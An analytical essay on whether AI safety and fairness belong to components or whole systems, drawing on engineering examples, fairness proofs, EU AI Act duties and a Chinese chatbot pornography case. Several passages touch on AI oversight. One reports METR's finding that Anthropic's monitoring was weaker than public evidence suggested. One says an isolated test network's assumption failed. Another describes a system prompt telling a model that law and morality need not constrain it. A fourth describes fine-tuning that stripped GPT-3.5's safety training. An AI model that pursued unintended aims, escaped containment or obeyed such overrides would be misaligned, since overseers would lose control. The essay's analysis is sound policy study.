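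An auditor can measure a review by planting errors in a copy of the program. Suppose the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and also find 9 genuine ones. If genuine errors are equally easy to spot, the program had about

9 / 0.75 = 12

of them, and 3 remain. That assumption is optimistic if the planted errors are mostly wrong numbers, because a missing exemption leaves nothing on the page to notice. The auditor should therefore delete some exemptions as well.

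## Whether risk belongs to the parts or to the whole

A benefits program could pass every check on its rules and still refuse people who qualify, for example if another agency's database sends it the wrong birth dates. People who work on safety disagree about whether to look for such risks in the parts of a system or in the whole. Legislators need an answer because several companies usually supply the parts, and a duty achieves little if it falls on a company that can't carry it out.

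### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it meets its specification. Safety means avoiding unacceptable losses, and it depends on how the parts of a system interact, including the people and organisations that run it.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors normally also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software probably treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all behaved as their designers expected, so more reliable versions of them would not have prevented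 the loss.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and ask how each command in the system could lead to one. A command can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, stopped too soon, or applied for too long. In the Tempe crash, the missing command was hard braking. This method can find dangers that don't involve a broken part, but it gives no probabilities and depends on what the analysts think of.

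The lander also shows that a danger caused by the interaction of parts can be removed by changing just one of them. Engineers had to understand the whole spacecraft to find the fault, but a small change to the software, to discard any signal from before the final descent, would probably have saved the lander.

A safe system can also contain an unreliable part. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a post on a personal blog, imagines a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable or flawed the model inside is, the worst result is a wrong label. That holds only if the label is the model's only way to affect anything. Anthropic's similar assumption about its isolated test network was wrong.

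### Fair parts in an unfair system

The hiring audits showed that several stages with acceptable impact ratios can produce an unacceptable total. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove a more general result. They call a classifier fair if it treats similar people similarly. For any two people *u* and *v*,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where *p* is a person's chance of a favourable result and *D* measures how much the two people differ for the task in question. If *D* is zero, they must have the same chance.

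Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and an employer competes for it with a seller of household goods. The seller wins whenever both bid. A new parent and another visitor are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. The seller bids for the new parent with probability 0.8 and for the other visitor with probability 0.2, which is fair for its own task because the new parent is much likelier to buy. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are then

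(1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 for the new parent and (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4 for the other visitor.

Both advertisers followed a fair rule, but one qualified person is four times as likely as the other to hear about the job. In the proof, the employer similarly bids for both people with probability *q*, so their chances of hearing about the job differ by *q* times the difference between the seller's two probabilities. This difference is nonzero whenever the employer sometimes bids and the seller treats the two people differently. Dwork and Ilvento extend this to every method of breaking ties. For almost any two tasks, some pair of fair classifiers is unfair when combined, though other pairs may remain fair.

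As a remedy, they also propose picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids. If each advertiser has an even chance of being picked, each visitor sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the website's average chance of filling the slot falls from 75% to 50%.

The employer might instead notice that its advertisement reaches too few women and bid more for all of them. The advertisement could then reach equal numbers of women and men because more women without children saw it, while mothers still rarely did. An audit by sex would not detect this. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components can't show whether a system is fair.

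### Can a model be safe by itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The attachment does the harm, and the model that wrote the email never receives it. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as software that scans incoming mail, to be placed where attackers use the output.

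They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about users' intentions, which a model often can't detect. Their argument is weaker for abilities, because a developer can remove a dangerous skill from a model without knowing who would have used it, although honest users then lose the skill too. Their essay also relied on research that found little added risk from open models in cybersecurity, but the models of 2026 are far better at attacking software than those of 2024.

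### The case for duties on model developers

A safeguard around a model works only while people can't run the model without it. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the filters, monitoring or threat of losing an account.

Government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off, so the test covered only the models, not the whole systems customers use. This method suits an open model, which users can also run without outside safeguards, but it exaggerates what an ordinary customer can do with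 a closed one.

Moonshot tried to make the next version less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company then ran its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
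| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts made a modest difference, preventing 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of the rest itself. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's model, or train the missing material back into Moonshot's. Still, Moonshot had few other options, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

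Ability was also decisive in an assessment of closed models. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited ability is the main protection, it can disappear when a more capable model is developed, even if the safeguards stay the same. Each new model therefore needs its own assessment, and safeguards will have to provide more of the protection.

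One supplier's mistake can also reach many systems at once. Suppose five clinics each wrongly reject 20% of suitable nurses. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

of the suitable nurses, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one vendor's model with the same cut-off, and it makes the same mistake each time, they will all reject the same 20%. An auditor at any single clinic would find an error rate of 20% in both cases. The vendor is in a much better position to notice the pattern, and can correct it for everyone.

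A company can't always fix the faults in a system it runs. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had trained it on personal data. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI restored the service after adding transparency measures and user rights, but didn't say publicly whether it had removed the data. OpenAI could have trained a new model without that data, but another company running the service on OpenAI's model could only have filtered the output or stopped using the model.

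### Where the model ends and the system begins

The EU's AI Act sets duties for both AI models and the systems that use them. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU, its provider must also assess and reduce them. The duties for high-risk AI apply to systems and depend on each system's purpose. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the same model could be high-risk in one use and not in another.

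The Act doesn't define "AI model" in general, so it is unclear which parts of a system belong to the model. Sun and colleagues propose that a current AI model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

| Element | Part of the model? |
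|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Yes |
| Small trained add-on that adjusts the weights | Yes |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | No |
| Documents that the system looks up | No |
| Temperature setting | No |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Only in some cases, if training produced it |

The last row creates a problem for hybrid pipelines. If a company replaces a list of banned words with a trained filter that does the same job, the filter may count as part of the model instead of the system. But elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues treat filters simply as system components. Another of their rules could resolve this inconsistency. Under that rule, trained parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single result and can't be used separately. Most trained filters can run alone, so it makes more sense to count them as separate models within the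 same system.

The two sets of duties also overlap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filters and gradual access among the ways to reduce a model's systemic risks, so a company can meet a duty about its model by changing the surrounding system. Sun and colleagues think a company that sells a model together with such safeguards should keep its duties as a model provider. They value the border between model and system only as a guide to who controls what, and would revise it if it stopped matching how responsibility is actually divided.

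### The AlienChat case

A criminal case in Shanghai depended partly on this distinction. In 2023, two developers built AlienChat, a companion app, on language models from outside China. It had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid. A court examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and found 3,618 of them (29%) obscene. In September 2025 it convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other a year and a half.

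The court blamed the system prompt, which allowed explicit sexual content and included a statement that morality, ethics and law need not constrain the model (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, blamed the foreign models. Zhou told the South China Morning Post that the models were prone to such responses at the time, and that the prompt was meant to make conversations more emotionally satisfying (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026).

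Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the same conclusion as the court's, because the developers changed the system but not the model. But the definitions only identify where the change was made, not how much of the content it caused. Zhou asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always lead to pornographic content. Suppose the original model produced obscene text in 2% of chats with a neutral prompt and 30% with the developers' prompt, while a stricter model produced it in 1% with either. The content would then come from the combination of model and prompt, and there would be no good way to attribute it to either part alone.

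Responsibility is easier to settle than causation here. The developers chose both the model and the prompt and could have checked the results. According to Zhang, they reviewed only the backgrounds of the chatbot's characters and did not substantively review what users or the chatbot wrote. The court also cited Chinese rules that make providers of generative AI services responsible, as producers, for the content.

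The appeal ended on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reports that the higher court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. Police and prosecutors had disagreed about the words "producing" and "disseminating" since the investigation began.

### Who is responsible after a change

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the clinics adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank nurses, they could become the provider of a high-risk system without having trained anything.

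A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) tests this idea on a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

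Ferrario would count a modified system as the same system if it has the same function, makes the same commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on) and meets them to the same degree. The new constraints and explanations change the commitments, so this is a new system unless the provider had planned for them. This test is better than counting edited parts because it is based on what patients and staff can rely on. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, since the smallest drop in accuracy would create a new system. It also combines all the commitments into one overall level, so better accuracy could hide worse fairness. Setting a separate tolerance for each commitment in advance would solve both problems.

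The provider in this example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If each institution adjusts its copy differently, testing one copy may be of little use in assessing another. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and mostly leaves the question to standards and sector-specific rules.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This rough measure of effort spares thousands of small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but it is a poor guide to danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

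Sun and colleagues describe two alternatives. One sorts changes by type, treating a system prompt as insubstantial and a jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions) as substantial, but AlienChat's prompt could be both a system prompt and a jailbreak. The other measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, which takes more resources but is closer to what matters. Neither alternative settles what counts as part of the model, which their own definitions try to do.

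### Guarantees with stated assumptions

Engineers often take a middle position between judging the parts and judging the whole. Each supplier guarantees how its part will behave under stated conditions, and whoever assembles the system must show that those conditions hold.

A comment on the post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod would be just as strong without a safety standard, but using it would be much less sensible, because the car maker relies on the standard to know what the rod can bear.

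Suppose a warehouse robot has a learned detector and a written braking rule. The detector's supplier guarantees that, in good light, it will report a standing adult at a distance of at least 4 metres. The brake's supplier guarantees a delay of no more than 0.5 seconds and then a deceleration of at least 1 m/s² on a dry floor. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres

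to stop, so it will stop before it reaches a person standing in its path. The assembler has to show that the warehouse is well lit, that the floor stays dry and that the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second. If a manager later raises the limit to 3 metres per second, the robot needs 6 metres. Both parts still meet their guarantees, but the system is unsafe, and the responsibility is clearly the manager's.

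Fairness can work in the same way. Suppose two students apply to the same two colleges, and each college admits one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2, a gap that their abilities just justify. Their chances of at least one offer are 0.19 and 0.36, so the gap grows to 0.17, which is unfair. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, the chances would be 0.84 and 0.91, and the gap would shrink to 0.07. In general, a second identical college multiplies the gap by

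2 − p(u) − p(v),

which is at most 1 when the two probabilities add up to at least 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove a version for larger systems. If the existing colleges are fair together and give every student at least an even chance of an offer, adding another fair college preserves fairness, provided it also gives every student at least an even chance. An assembler could check those conditions without knowing how any college decides. The calculation does assume that the colleges decide independently, which may not be true if they use the same vendor's model.

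The main objection is that learned parts rarely support guarantees like the detector's. A supplier can usually report only how often a model was right on a set of test cases. Suppose the detector misses everyone in a dark raincoat and nobody else. If 1 in 1,000 test images shows such a coat, it scores 99.9%. In a loading bay where 1 worker in 20 wears one, it detects only 95% of people. The assembler can measure the light but would have no reason to count raincoats, because the supplier didn't know they mattered. A guarantee is even harder to give for a language model, since nobody can list the conditions under which it gives good advice.

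This is a serious objection to guarantees about a model's judgement, but less so to guarantees about its limits. The robot's maker could add a written rule that stops the robot whenever a laser scanner finds any object within 3.5 metres, whatever the detector reports. The guarantee would depend on the scanner, the brake and the speed limit, which engineers can test directly. But the robot would also stop for every stray box, so the detector's ability to tell people from other obstacles would no longer be useful.
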